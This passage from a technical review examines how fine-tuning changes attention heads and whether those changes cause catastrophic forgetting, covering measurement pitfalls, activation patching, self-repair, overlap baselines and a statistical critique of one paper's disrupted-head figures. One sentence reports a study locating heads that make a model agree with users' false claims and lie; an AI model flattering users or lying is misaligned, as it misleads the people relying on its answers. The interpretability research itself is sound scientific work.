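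KL divergence also does not depend on how far attention has moved. Redirecting the weight of 0.7 to the fourth token instead of the second would still give 1.68 bits. Earth mover's distance multiplies the weight that has to move by the number of token positions it travels, which gives 0.6 for the second token and 1.8 for the fourth.

A rise in entropy does not show damage either. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. When the classifier read only the first token's vector, the entropy of that token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers. When it read the average over all tokens, entropy changed little and even fell in the last layer. They think the first token had to gather information from the whole sentence,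 so its broader attention was probably part of learning the task. They consider entropy insufficient by itself and also report earth mover's distance.

All these measures depend on the test texts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code but puts almost all its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text. If fine-tuning disrupted what this head does on code, a comparison on Wikipedia articles could easily show no change.

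### Attention that never affects the output

A head uses its attention weights only to average value vectors, so if two tokens have the same value vector, it makes no difference which of them the head attends to. If this is true of the first two tokens in the example, the redirection from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) leaves the head's output unchanged, even though the KL divergence is 1.68 bits.

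Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to remove the part of a pattern that has no effect. Put the value vectors in the rows of a matrix V, so that the head's average is aV. Any direction u with uV = 0 is a change in attention that cannot alter the average. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … that spans all such directions, and subtracting a's components along them leaves the effective attention:

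a_eff = a − sum over i of (a · u_i) u_i

In the example, if the values are otherwise independent of each other, the only such vector is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. The old row's component along it is (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0), and the new row's is (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0). Subtracting each component from its row gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) in both cases, so effective attention hasn't changed.

Real heads have many directions like this whenever a text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. With 1,000 tokens and values 128 numbers long, at least 872 of the 1,000 independent directions have no effect. But effective attention weights can be negative or greater than 1, so one can't compute entropy or KL divergence from them.

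In BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks, Sun and Marasović found that vertical stripes made up 18 to 36 percent of ordinary attention patterns but only 5 to 15 percent of effective ones, so much of the attention to BERT's separator token evidently had no effect. Using effective attention hardly changed the ranking of layers by how much fine-tuning had altered them, as measured by cosine similarity. The last two layers changed most with either kind of attention.

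The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small change in attention can have a large effect. As *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains, many heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", a token whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. If a head's weight on the sink falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the other tokens share the difference in proportion, their total weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The head's output also doubles, though the KL divergence is only 0.05 bits.

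### Output and causal role

Measuring the head's output directly avoids both mistakes. If o is the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at some position before fine-tuning, and o′ is the vector it adds there afterwards, the relative change is ‖o′ − o‖ / ‖o‖, averaged over positions and texts. This measure also captures changes in what the head copies. It doesn't show whether the change comes from the head itself or from earlier layers, or whether later layers use the part of the output that changed.

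Causal role is closer to what matters for forgetting. On a given task,

causal effect of a head = score with the head intact − score with the head ablated

and the change in role is the effect after fine-tuning minus the effect before. Patching between the two versions on the same input, known as cross-model activation patching, tests the change itself. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), patching one group of heads from either of two fine-tuned models into the original Llama-7B was enough to raise its score to theirs, on a task about keeping track of objects. To study forgetting, one copies in the other direction, from the old model to the forgetful one, and computes

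share restored = (patched score − score after) / (score before − score after)

If a skill fell from 80 to 50 points and patching one head brings it to 62, the patch recovers 40 percent of the loss. Copying the head's contribution after W_O is safest because the two models may scale their values differently.

Patching needs controls, because copying in any part of the old model might help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, and counts an effect only if it exceeds theirs. A single random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, forced sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model to attend to the right part of an image or to a wrong part, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. The difference was 0.17 for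 the best of their 12 selected sets, but ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 for random sets from the same layers, so comparing against just one random set could have made the selected heads look either better or worse than random.

The way the input is corrupted also affects which heads appear causal. On a task where GPT-2 small has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found mostly different causal heads with token replacement than with random noise. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same corruption method both times.

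Since patching every head is slow, some researchers learn a multiplier for each head instead, and others rank heads by the size of their gradients. Like weight distance, gradient size can change even when the model's predictions don't. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the query and key matrices of trained models without changing any predictions, then removed the heads that the gradients ranked lowest. In the most extreme of 14 tests, the rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model classified 94.84 percent of film reviews correctly and the other 50.92 percent, about the same as guessing.

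### When other heads compensate

The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are one case of a wider problem with ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer of a language model made another layer compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured this for single heads on ordinary training text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. Since ablation removes nearly all of that,

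self-repair ≈ direct effect − drop in the correct token's score

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A model can also compensate without a spare head. Before the final matrix, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything else, and Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. Heads that normally oppose the ablated one also contribute. In GPT-2 small, two negative heads suppress names that earlier heads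 have copied, so they have less to suppress once the three name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair after that removal to these two heads.

Self-repair may itself change during fine-tuning, which could mislead research on forgetting. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 both before and after fine-tuning, but self-repair grows from 0.1 to 0.4. The drop from ablating the head then shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, as if the head had lost three quarters of its role, when only its backups have changed. Reporting the direct effect alongside the ablation result would show that the head's own contribution hadn't changed.

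### Comparing groups before and after

To find out whether a functional group has survived, researchers apply the same test to both versions of the model and compare the two sets of heads. The usual score is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The clusters from before and after training must first be matched, because the algorithm numbers them arbitrarily. One way is to compute the overlap between every old and new cluster, then choose the pairing with the highest total overlap. Suppose the six heads from the earlier clustering example form the clusters {A, B}, {C, D, F} and {E} before training, and {E, F}, {A, B} and {C, D} after it. The best pairing gives overlaps of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and only head F has changed cluster. But F made the same move without any training when the earlier example left out one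 measurement.

Some overlap also arises by chance. If two sets of a and b heads are drawn at random from N, each head in the first set has a probability of b/N of being in the second, so they share ab/N heads on average. Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the probability of sharing exactly k, which follows the hypergeometric distribution:

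P(k) = C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

An ordinary overlap between two sets of heads can look meaningful if it isn't compared with chance. Li and colleagues compared induction heads with the heads that mattered for various tasks, and the highest overlap in any of their four models was 16.66 percent, for a question-answering task in GPT-2 small. The sets had 24 and 109 heads, and 19 heads were in both. But GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so chance alone would give 24 × 109 / 144 = 18.2 shared heads. On another question-answering task, the overlap of 12.96 percent came from 14 shared heads, fewer than the 16.3 expected by chance.

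Two groups of a and b heads, chosen at random from N, share ab/N heads on average, but this baseline can be too low if both groups are concentrated in the same layers. For two random sets of 10 heads from 1,024, the expected overlap is 0.1 heads, but if both sets come from the same layer of 32 heads, it is 3.1. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore shuffles heads only within their layers. Of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, the top 72 for agreeing with a user's false claims and the top 72 for lying had 57 in common. None of 10,000 such shuffles produced an overlap that large.

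In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave the models prompts containing a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and looked for the heads that pushed the answer towards the prompt or towards the model's own knowledge. Instruction tuning cut the share of answers that followed a brief false claim from 65–87 percent to 22–37 percent. Yet eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Only two or three heads in each model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring stored knowledge. A group can therefore keep most of its members and their roles while the model's behaviour changes a great deal.

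Ablation supported the choice of heads. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the share of answers following it by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models, while suppressing random heads from late layers had almost no effect. The effect was smaller in the tuned models, but Pandere and colleagues point out that these seldom followed the false claim to begin with, so the share had less room to fall. The same problem affects studies of forgetting, because ablating a head can't do much harm to a skill the model has already lost.

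### The noise floor

If two sets of heads overlap more than chance predicts, they are related, but fine-tuning may not have caused their differences. To judge its effect, one needs to know how much the sets differ without fine-tuning. Kadir and Sonntag selected 100 heads twice from the same model. When the selections used two halves of the same data, they shared 96 to 99 heads. When the source of the images changed, they typically shared 84. Changing the type of question left 55 in common, and changing which tokens' attention was measured left 49, a Jaccard overlap of only 0.32.

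Circuits can be much less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their data 100 times and searched for the circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the connections in any two of these circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. In one case, changing two settings of the search method reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Part of the instability comes from approximations in the search, since a refined method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gave circuits that were at least as stable and often more so. If repeated searches of one model give circuits that overlap by 0.56, the same overlap between circuits found before and after fine-tuning is no evidence of change.

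High agreement can also be an artefact of how ties are broken. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many heads had exactly the same score, and the software always broke ties in the same order. Breaking ties at random cut the overlap to about 0.03.

Rerunning an unchanged model on the same texts gives a change of exactly zero on measures such as KL divergence, so the noise floor has to be measured another way. One option is to use a copy of the model that has trained a little longer on material it already knew and has forgotten nothing. Without such a comparison, even a cut-off for "disrupted" heads that looks strict, such as 2.5 standard deviations, can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

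## Does sequential fine-tuning severely disrupt 15 to 23 percent of heads?

Gustav Olaf Yunus Laitinen Imanov's *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (January 2026) reports that sequential fine-tuning severely disrupts 15 to 23 percent of a model's attention heads. This is the best-known figure on attention heads and forgetting, but it is unreliable. The paper defines "severe" using a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations, and the upper end of the range is incompatible with that definition unless the paper leaves out something essential about how it was applied. Some of the paper's measurements also require access to model weights that only the companies owning the models have. In mid-2026 Laitinen Imanov replaced the text with a version that no longer contains the percentage.

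### What the January version reports

The paper covers six language models and twelve task sequences. A head counts as severely disrupted if its change lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean change. Disruption was heaviest in the lower layers, nearest the input, and attention entropy rose by 1.8 to 2.4 bits. That would be a large change, because each extra bit corresponds to spreading attention evenly over twice as many tokens. A head that used to divide its attention equally among 4 tokens would now divide it among 14 to 21.

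Other evidence on which layers change most is mixed. Several studies find that the last layers do, but *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* gives some support for the lower layers. When errors were added to the training data, attention patterns changed mostly in the first layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and from the first to the middle layers of Llama 2. However, the changes were very small in every model and task, even where the errors hurt performance.

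Laitinen Imanov also reports that only 31 percent of the disrupted heads were highly active on the new task. We need the same figure for the undisrupted heads to judge whether this means that most of the disruption was collateral damage, rather than the new task taking over heads it needed. If 31 percent of the undisrupted heads were highly active too, disruption was unrelated to how much the new task used a head. If only 10 percent were, highly active heads were about three times as common among the disrupted heads, which would mean that fine-tuning disproportionately disrupted the heads the new task used.

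In two intervention experiments, freezing the attention weights during fine-tuning reduced forgetting by 64 percent, and ablating the most disrupted heads after fine-tuning restored 47 percent of the lost performance. For a skill that fell from 80 to 50 points, freezing would have limited the drop to 10.8 points, and ablation would raise the score to 64.1.

The paper puts these findings into a three-stage account of forgetting:

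1. Gradient interference: the new task's gradients conflict with what the attention weights learned before.
2. Representational drift: the vectors in the middle layers move away from those the old task relied on.
3. Loss flattening: the old task's loss surface becomes flatter around the model's weights.

The first two stages fit together well enough, since a change in the lower layers' heads also changes what the middle layers read.

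The third is harder to accept as a cause, because a flatter minimum should protect the old task. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cδ². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 1.0 if the curvature is 200, but by only 0.1 if it is 20. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied this idea by training models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions of the loss, and forgetting went down on three fine-tuning datasets. Ung and colleagues likewise found that sharper minima went with more forgetting. A model that has left the old minimum may well end up somewhere flat, but then the flatness is a result of the forgetting.

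### What it would mean if ablation restored the skill

The ablation result is the most interesting claim in the paper. Fine-tuning can harm an old skill by making a head stop contributing something useful or start contributing something harmful. Ablation removes whatever the head still provides, so it can't restore a missing contribution. If the old skill improves when the head is removed, the head's current output must be interfering with that skill.

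If the result is right, the changed heads interfere with the old skill, and the rest of the model retains enough of that skill to recover almost half of the loss. The remaining 53 percent would come from other changes, such as damage to the feed-forward blocks or useful contributions that the heads no longer make. Patching in the heads' old outputs would be a good companion experiment because it both removes the harmful contribution and restores the useful one.

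This reading depends on how the same heads behaved before fine-tuning. Some heads, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, lower a model's score even before fine-tuning. If removing the "disrupted" heads from the original model also raised its score on the old task, then fine-tuning did not make them harmful. The comparison with random heads from the same layers also matters, for the reasons Kadir and Sonntag's experiments showed.

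A recovery of this size would also be surprising if the ablation covered nearly all of the disrupted heads. In Pinier and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-70B, removing a random 16 percent of the heads seriously damaged the model. For a model to improve after losing a similar share, the removed heads would have to do a lot of harm while contributing very little.

### Why 23 percent is impossible under the paper's definition

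Suppose that N heads change by amounts x₁ to x_N, with mean m and standard deviation s. By definition,

s² = (1/N) × sum over i of (x_i − m)²

Let p be the share of heads that lie more than 2.5s from the mean. Each of them adds more than (2.5s)² = 6.25s² to the sum, and no other head can add less than zero. Therefore

s² > p × 6.25s²

and p must be less than 1/6.25, or 16 percent. This is a case of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any set of numbers, however skewed. No set of heads can have 23 percent of its members more than 2.5 standard deviations from its own mean.

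Larger changes don't make the outlying heads easier to detect, because they also raise the mean and standard deviation used to identify outliers. Suppose 23 heads out of 100 change by 10 units and the other 77 don't change. The mean is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so the 23 heads are only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If they change by 1,000 units instead, the mean and standard deviation also grow a hundredfold, and the heads are still 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

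The limit of 16 percent counts heads on both sides of the mean. If x measures the size of a head's change, a head far below the mean has changed unusually little, and it would be odd to call it severely disrupted. Counting only heads above the mean lowers the limit to 1/(1 + 2.5²), or 13.8 percent, so at most 13 heads in the 100-head example could pass the cut-off. Even the lower end of the published range, 15 percent, is then impossible.

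Counting heads on both sides of the mean, 15 percent is possible but would require a very unusual distribution. The disrupted heads would account for at least 0.15 × 6.25 = 94 percent of the variance, and the other 85 percent of heads would have to lie typically within 0.27 standard deviations of the mean. If the changes followed a normal distribution, only 1.2 percent of heads would be beyond the cut-off on the two sides combined, or about 13 of the 1,024 heads in a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

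The percentages could still be right if the mean and standard deviation came from a different set of heads, such as those of a copy trained further on familiar material to measure the noise floor. Any share up to 100 percent would then be possible, and a count of 23 percent would be informative, but this is not the measure the paper defines. Calculating one mean and one standard deviation from all the runs pooled together would not help much either. Individual runs could then exceed 16 percent, but the share across all the pooled heads would still have to be below 16 percent, which leaves little room when the lowest published figure is 15.

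### Other problems with the evidence

The paper contradicts itself by stating in one place that a model forgets dissimilar tasks most and in another that it forgets similar tasks most. The three-stage account depends on which is true, because the gradients of similar tasks should usually point in similar directions. If the model forgets similar tasks most, gradient interference needs a different explanation, perhaps that these tasks use the same heads but require different outputs from them.

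The paper also gives internal statistics for closed models that Laitinen Imanov could reach only through an API, which lets outsiders send prompts and receive answers. Calculating a head's attention entropy requires its attention weights, and calculating gradient interference requires the gradients, but a normal API supplies neither. The problem extends to any range or average that includes the closed models, so it can affect the paper's summary figures too.

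The only evidence on functional groups is a supplementary figure showing heads sorted into clusters. The text doesn't specify which measurements went into the clustering, which algorithm produced it or how the number of clusters was chosen. These choices can move a head from one group to another, as they did in the toy example with six heads. The figure therefore gives no usable evidence that fine-tuning damages some functional groups more than others.

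### The mid-2026 version

The replacement has the same title and entry on arXiv, the preprint server, but describes a different study. PulseAugur's *New Study Mechanistically Analyzes Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, an AI-generated summary on a site that tracks new research, lists it as the second version. The replacement uses closed models released in June 2026, so it can't be older than that month. A citation without a version number could refer to either study.

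| | January 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 20, of which 10 are closed and 10 have public weights |
| Share of heads severely disrupted | 15 to 23 percent | Not given |
| Clustering of heads | Supplementary figure | None |
| Most susceptible part | Attention heads in lower layers | Feed-forward blocks in middle layers |
| Closed models | Internal statistics | Changes in the meaning of their answers |

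The new list of models includes the closed models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 High and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6-27B. The finding that attention entropy rises in early layers remains, but in a weaker form. Laitinen Imanov now locates the main damage in the feed-forward blocks from the middle of the model onwards. He also explains it differently, describing the middle layers as a hub for meaning that has to change a lot when a model adapts to a new field.

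Many recent models, including Llama 4, are mixtures of experts. Their feed-forward blocks consist of several parallel networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. Attention could contribute to forgetting in such a model even if the damage appears in the experts. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* argues that these models often mix several types of information before the router chooses experts. One expert then receives very different learning signals, which makes it easier for new training to overwrite old knowledge. The paper proposes routing different parts of the information separately. On this account, forgetting comes from how the heads' outputs are combined and doesn't require any individual head to be disrupted.

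The mid-2026 version adds a training method, Low-Rank Circuit Projection, which tries to prevent updates from affecting the old task. It finds the k main directions of a layer's activity on that task, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and multiplies each gradient by P = I − UUᵀ. If an old input x lies entirely within those directions, Px = 0 and the update leaves the layer's response to x unchanged. Laitinen Imanov tested it on Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters, which learned programming and then mathematics:

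| Training method | Final score on code | Final score on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.1 | 76.8 |
| LoRA | 58.4 | 70.1 |
| Replaying 10 percent of old data | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Low-Rank Circuit Projection | 74.8 | 75.1 |

Those results used a number of directions equal to a fifth of the layer's width. With two fifths, the code score rose to 78.1 but the mathematics score fell to 61.4. The method targets parts of the model that a separate algorithm marks as critical, so its success would be at most indirect evidence about which components cause forgetting.

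The new version doesn't fully solve the problem with closed models. For these models, it analyses only their answers, which outsiders can study. Yet its appendix advertises "activation maps for all 20 models" in the project's repository, and no one could make such maps for the ten closed models through an ordinary API. According to the paper, the code for the open models is public, but the logs, saved API responses and prompts for the closed ones are available only on request. The paper also shows signs of careless preparation. One reference expands ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, as "Micro-Conference on Machine Learning", and gives co-author Luketina's surname as "Modifiers".

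### Independent tests

Nobody appears to have replicated either version. The closest test is in *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026), which cites the paper as one of several that locate forgetting in conflicting places. Han and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to correlational measures, such as how far weights move. That criticism doesn't apply to the January version's freezing and ablation results, which come from interventions, but Han and colleagues also ran freezing experiments.

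They fine-tuned three small models on instructions in English or Korean, while keeping either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights at their original values. Forgetting was the average rise in loss on English text, code and mathematics. The table gives the reduction in forgetting and, in brackets, the change in how much the model learned from the new data, all in percent:

| Model and data | Attention frozen | Feed-forward blocks frozen |
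|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, English | 16.0 (−1.0) | 27.9 (−5.8) |
| Pythia-410M, Korean | 42.7 (−0.7) | 8.2 (−23.1) |
| Pythia-1.4B, English | 7.0 (−0.5) | 39.7 (−3.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B, Korean | 30.2 (+0.4) | 47.8 (−16.3) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, English | 17.2 (−1.5) | 44.8 (−15.4) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Korean | 15.5 (+0.1) | 26.1 (−26.3) |

Freezing attention never reduced forgetting by close to the 64 percent reported in the January paper. Freezing the feed-forward blocks reduced forgetting more in five of the six cases, but it also impaired learning far more. Because freezing attention impaired learning so little, its contribution is interesting even where it was modest. The experiments aren't a direct replication, because the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and went through one round of fine-tuning instead of a sequence. Han and colleagues also leave open whether attention makes an independent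 contribution, since freezing a whole type of component fixes a large share of the weights.

In other experiments, they found much of the damage outside the attention and feed-forward blocks. When models continued training on Korean text, the scores of tokens rare in that text drifted down. Freezing the least active entries of the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores, removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing the bottom six layers instead made forgetting 2.5 percent worse and reduced learning by 11.4 percent, so lower-layer heads can't have been the main cause there.

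Interpreting a freezing result also requires measuring how much the model learned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports less forgetting from the opposite intervention, freezing the feed-forward blocks and training only attention. It attributes this to the model learning fewer new facts, and finds the same relationship regardless of which weights are restricted. Freezing attention could reduce forgetting by 64 percent for the same reason, even if no head had been interfering with the old tasks.

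## Which heads change most, and are they the ones behind the forgetting?

Fine-tuning usually changes attention patterns most in the last layers, although one search model learned its new task mainly in the middle layers. Few researchers have tested, head by head, whether the heads that change most also cause forgetting. The evidence so far suggests only a weak connection, because heads and layers can change a lot without mattering much to a task.

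### The last layers

The finding goes back to 2019, when Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks and compared each head's attention patterns before and after. The last two layers changed most in every task except one, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. They concluded that these layers hold task-specific information, while earlier layers hold more basic knowledge of language. Later studies by Mosbach and colleagues and by Sun and Marasović found the largest changes in the last two or three layers of similar models.

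A change in a late head's attention pattern may originate in earlier layers, where small changes from training can add up and alter the head's input.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found that some heads were harmful to the task the model had just learned. They disabled heads in the fine-tuned models by making them attend equally to every token. In each task, disabling the right head raised the score, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 3.2 points, although that layer was not among those that had changed most. (RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so the gain amounts to about nine answers.)

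How widely the change spreads across heads also differs between models. In *DeformAr*, a doctoral thesis on finding names in text, Younes (2025) compared the heads of an English and an Arabic BERT model before and after fine-tuning. The change was widespread in the English model and more localised in the Arabic one.

### A search model that learned in the middle layers

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies RankLLaMA, a search ranker made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA. RankLLaMA reads a query followed by a document and scores the document's relevance.

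For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they measured how much attention went to certain kinds of token pair, such as two copies of the same word. They left out attention to the first token, which acts as a sink:

share = attention on pairs of the chosen kind / all attention not on the first token

If a token in the document gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, 0.05 to the query and 0.15 to the rest of the document, its share for the query is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 percent. These are the changes after fine-tuning:

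| Kind of attention | Layers where it rose | Layers where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Between identical words | 32 | 11 to 31 |
| To rare words | 8 to 19 | 20 to 32 |
| From the document to the query | 8 to 22 | No clear trend |

The first row is hard to interpret because a token that attends to itself counts as a match. Perlman and colleagues attribute the rise in the last layer to this. Part of the fall elsewhere may also come from heads attending less to their own position. The researchers suspect that some heads learned to match words by meaning, which their test for identical words can't detect.

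To find out which changes mattered, one set of tests restored the original attention weights in a few heads or layers and kept all the other LoRA changes. Another set kept the attention changes only in the chosen heads or layers and restored the original attention weights everywhere else. Restoring weights suits the study of fine-tuning better than ordinary ablation because it leaves the head in place and measures what it gained from fine-tuning.

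The rankings were scored with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant document always comes first. On 50 queries with 100 candidate documents each, the original model scored 0.199 and RankLLaMA scored 0.911. Keeping the attention changes in only six consecutive layers between layers 10 and 18 raised the score by over 0.4, more than half the full improvement. Reverting layers 13 to 18 hurt ranking most, and layer 29 was also important.

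The gain of 0.4 overstates what those heads contributed, because every test kept the LoRA changes to all the feed-forward blocks. Keeping the attention changes in any single layer other than 14 or 29 gave nearly the same gain, as one would expect if the feed-forward blocks accounted for much of it.

Fine-tuning attention helped ranking more in the layers where attention to rare words rose more, with a correlation of 0.92 across windows of six layers. The correlation was 0.71 for attention from the document to the query. But neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, and a 32-layer model has room for only five windows that don't overlap, so the correlations rest on far fewer independent data points than there are windows.

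Perlman and colleagues did not test whether RankLLaMA had forgotten anything, but they found that several heads in layers 19 to 32 separated relevant from irrelevant documents slightly better with their original weights. Fine-tuning had therefore changed some heads without helping the new task. Repeating the reversion tests on an old task would show whether those changes also harmed old skills. If they did, developers could undo them without hurting the new task.

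### Attention change and lost skills in an image model

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, directly compared internal changes with forgetting. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, and it can sort pictures into categories without special training for them. Xia fine-tuned it on satellite images or photographs of pets, using full fine-tuning or LoRA at four learning rates, with three runs of each combination. Xia measured forgetting by how much of its original accuracy the model kept on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of animals and everyday objects.

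Xia measured the attention entropy of the token that summarises the image. Blocks 7 to 12, the second half of the model, accounted for a median of 93 percent of the change in entropy. With full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, entropy in the first four blocks stayed within 1.8 percent of its original value, while entropy in the last block fell by 18.5 percent on the pet photographs.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a model represents a set of images before and after fine-tuning. For every pair of images, one takes the dot product of their vectors, after subtracting the average vector. This gives a table of similarities K for the old model and a table L for the new one, and

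CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K · L multiplies matching entries and adds them up. CKA is simply the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the images keep the same relations to each other, even if all the vectors have rotated together.

These are the average results for satellite images, at the learning rate that worked best for each method:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
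| Accuracy on satellite images | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Change in attention entropy | +0.99% | +0.98% |
| CKA with the original model | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy retained | 41.2% | 86.4% |

Attention entropy rose by the same amount, but full fine-tuning caused far more forgetting. Across all 48 runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy retained, compared with 0.36 for the change in entropy.

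The direction of the entropy change seems to depend on the task. Attention usually broadened when the task was to recognise land use, which can be done from texture across a whole image. It narrowed when the task was to recognise a pet's breed, which means looking at one object. Xia predicted that attention would broaden on a set of textures and narrow on traffic signs. In the later blocks, it broadened in seven of the eight texture settings and none of the eight traffic-sign settings.

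The size of the entropy change, regardless of direction, is a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.84. But higher learning rates generally increased both forgetting and every kind of internal change, so almost any measure of size, including CKA, should correlate with forgetting. Xia presents all these results only as correlations. CKA computed from the first four blocks alone still had a correlation of 0.92, so the representations in those blocks tracked forgetting even though their attention entropy had barely changed.

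One comparison comes closer to testing whether larger weight changes cause more forgetting. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning did at a lower one, yet the model retained 83.8 percent of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3 percent after full fine-tuning. A large change at the end of the network was thus less harmful than a smaller one spread throughout it. Because the last block also contains a feed-forward part, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the attention heads.

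### Do the layers that change most matter most?

In a 2026 study of representational change and causal importance, Li and colleagues asked which attention heads in language models change most during fine-tuning and whether those heads cause the forgetting. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on each of six datasets separately. The datasets covered judging the sentiment of reviews (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA) and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). They measured each head's change by KL divergence and averaged it by layer.

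For importance, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. All components write to the same residual stream, so each one connects to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately, and patching them one by one would take a separate run for each. The approximation works as follows:

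1. Make a corrupted copy of each input that lacks the information needed for the task. Li and colleagues masked the words that expressed sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the difference in each component's output. For a sending component u, call this difference Δ_u.
3. On the original input, calculate the task score, which is the correct token's score minus that of the best wrong token. For answers and translations, add this up over all the tokens.
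4. Compute the gradient of the task score with respect to each component's input. For a receiving component v, call this g_v.
5. Score the edge from u to v as the absolute value of the average of g_v · Δ_u over all examples.

Suppose a head's output differs by (0.3, 0.1) between the two inputs, and the gradient at a later head's input is (2, −1). The dot product is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so corrupting this connection should lower the task score by about 0.5. Scoring every connection this way takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per example.

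The method assumes that the task score responds linearly to changes in activations. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its input has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the input entirely might redirect its attention completely. Averaging over examples can also hide an edge that helps on some and hurts on others.

Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and counted the components at either end as important. They then actually patched the edges, and corrupting the top 400 cut performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random ones. The damage from random edges is surprisingly large, since 400 edges are less than 0.1 percent of the total in Llama-2-7B, which has more than half a million even if each head's three inputs count as one.

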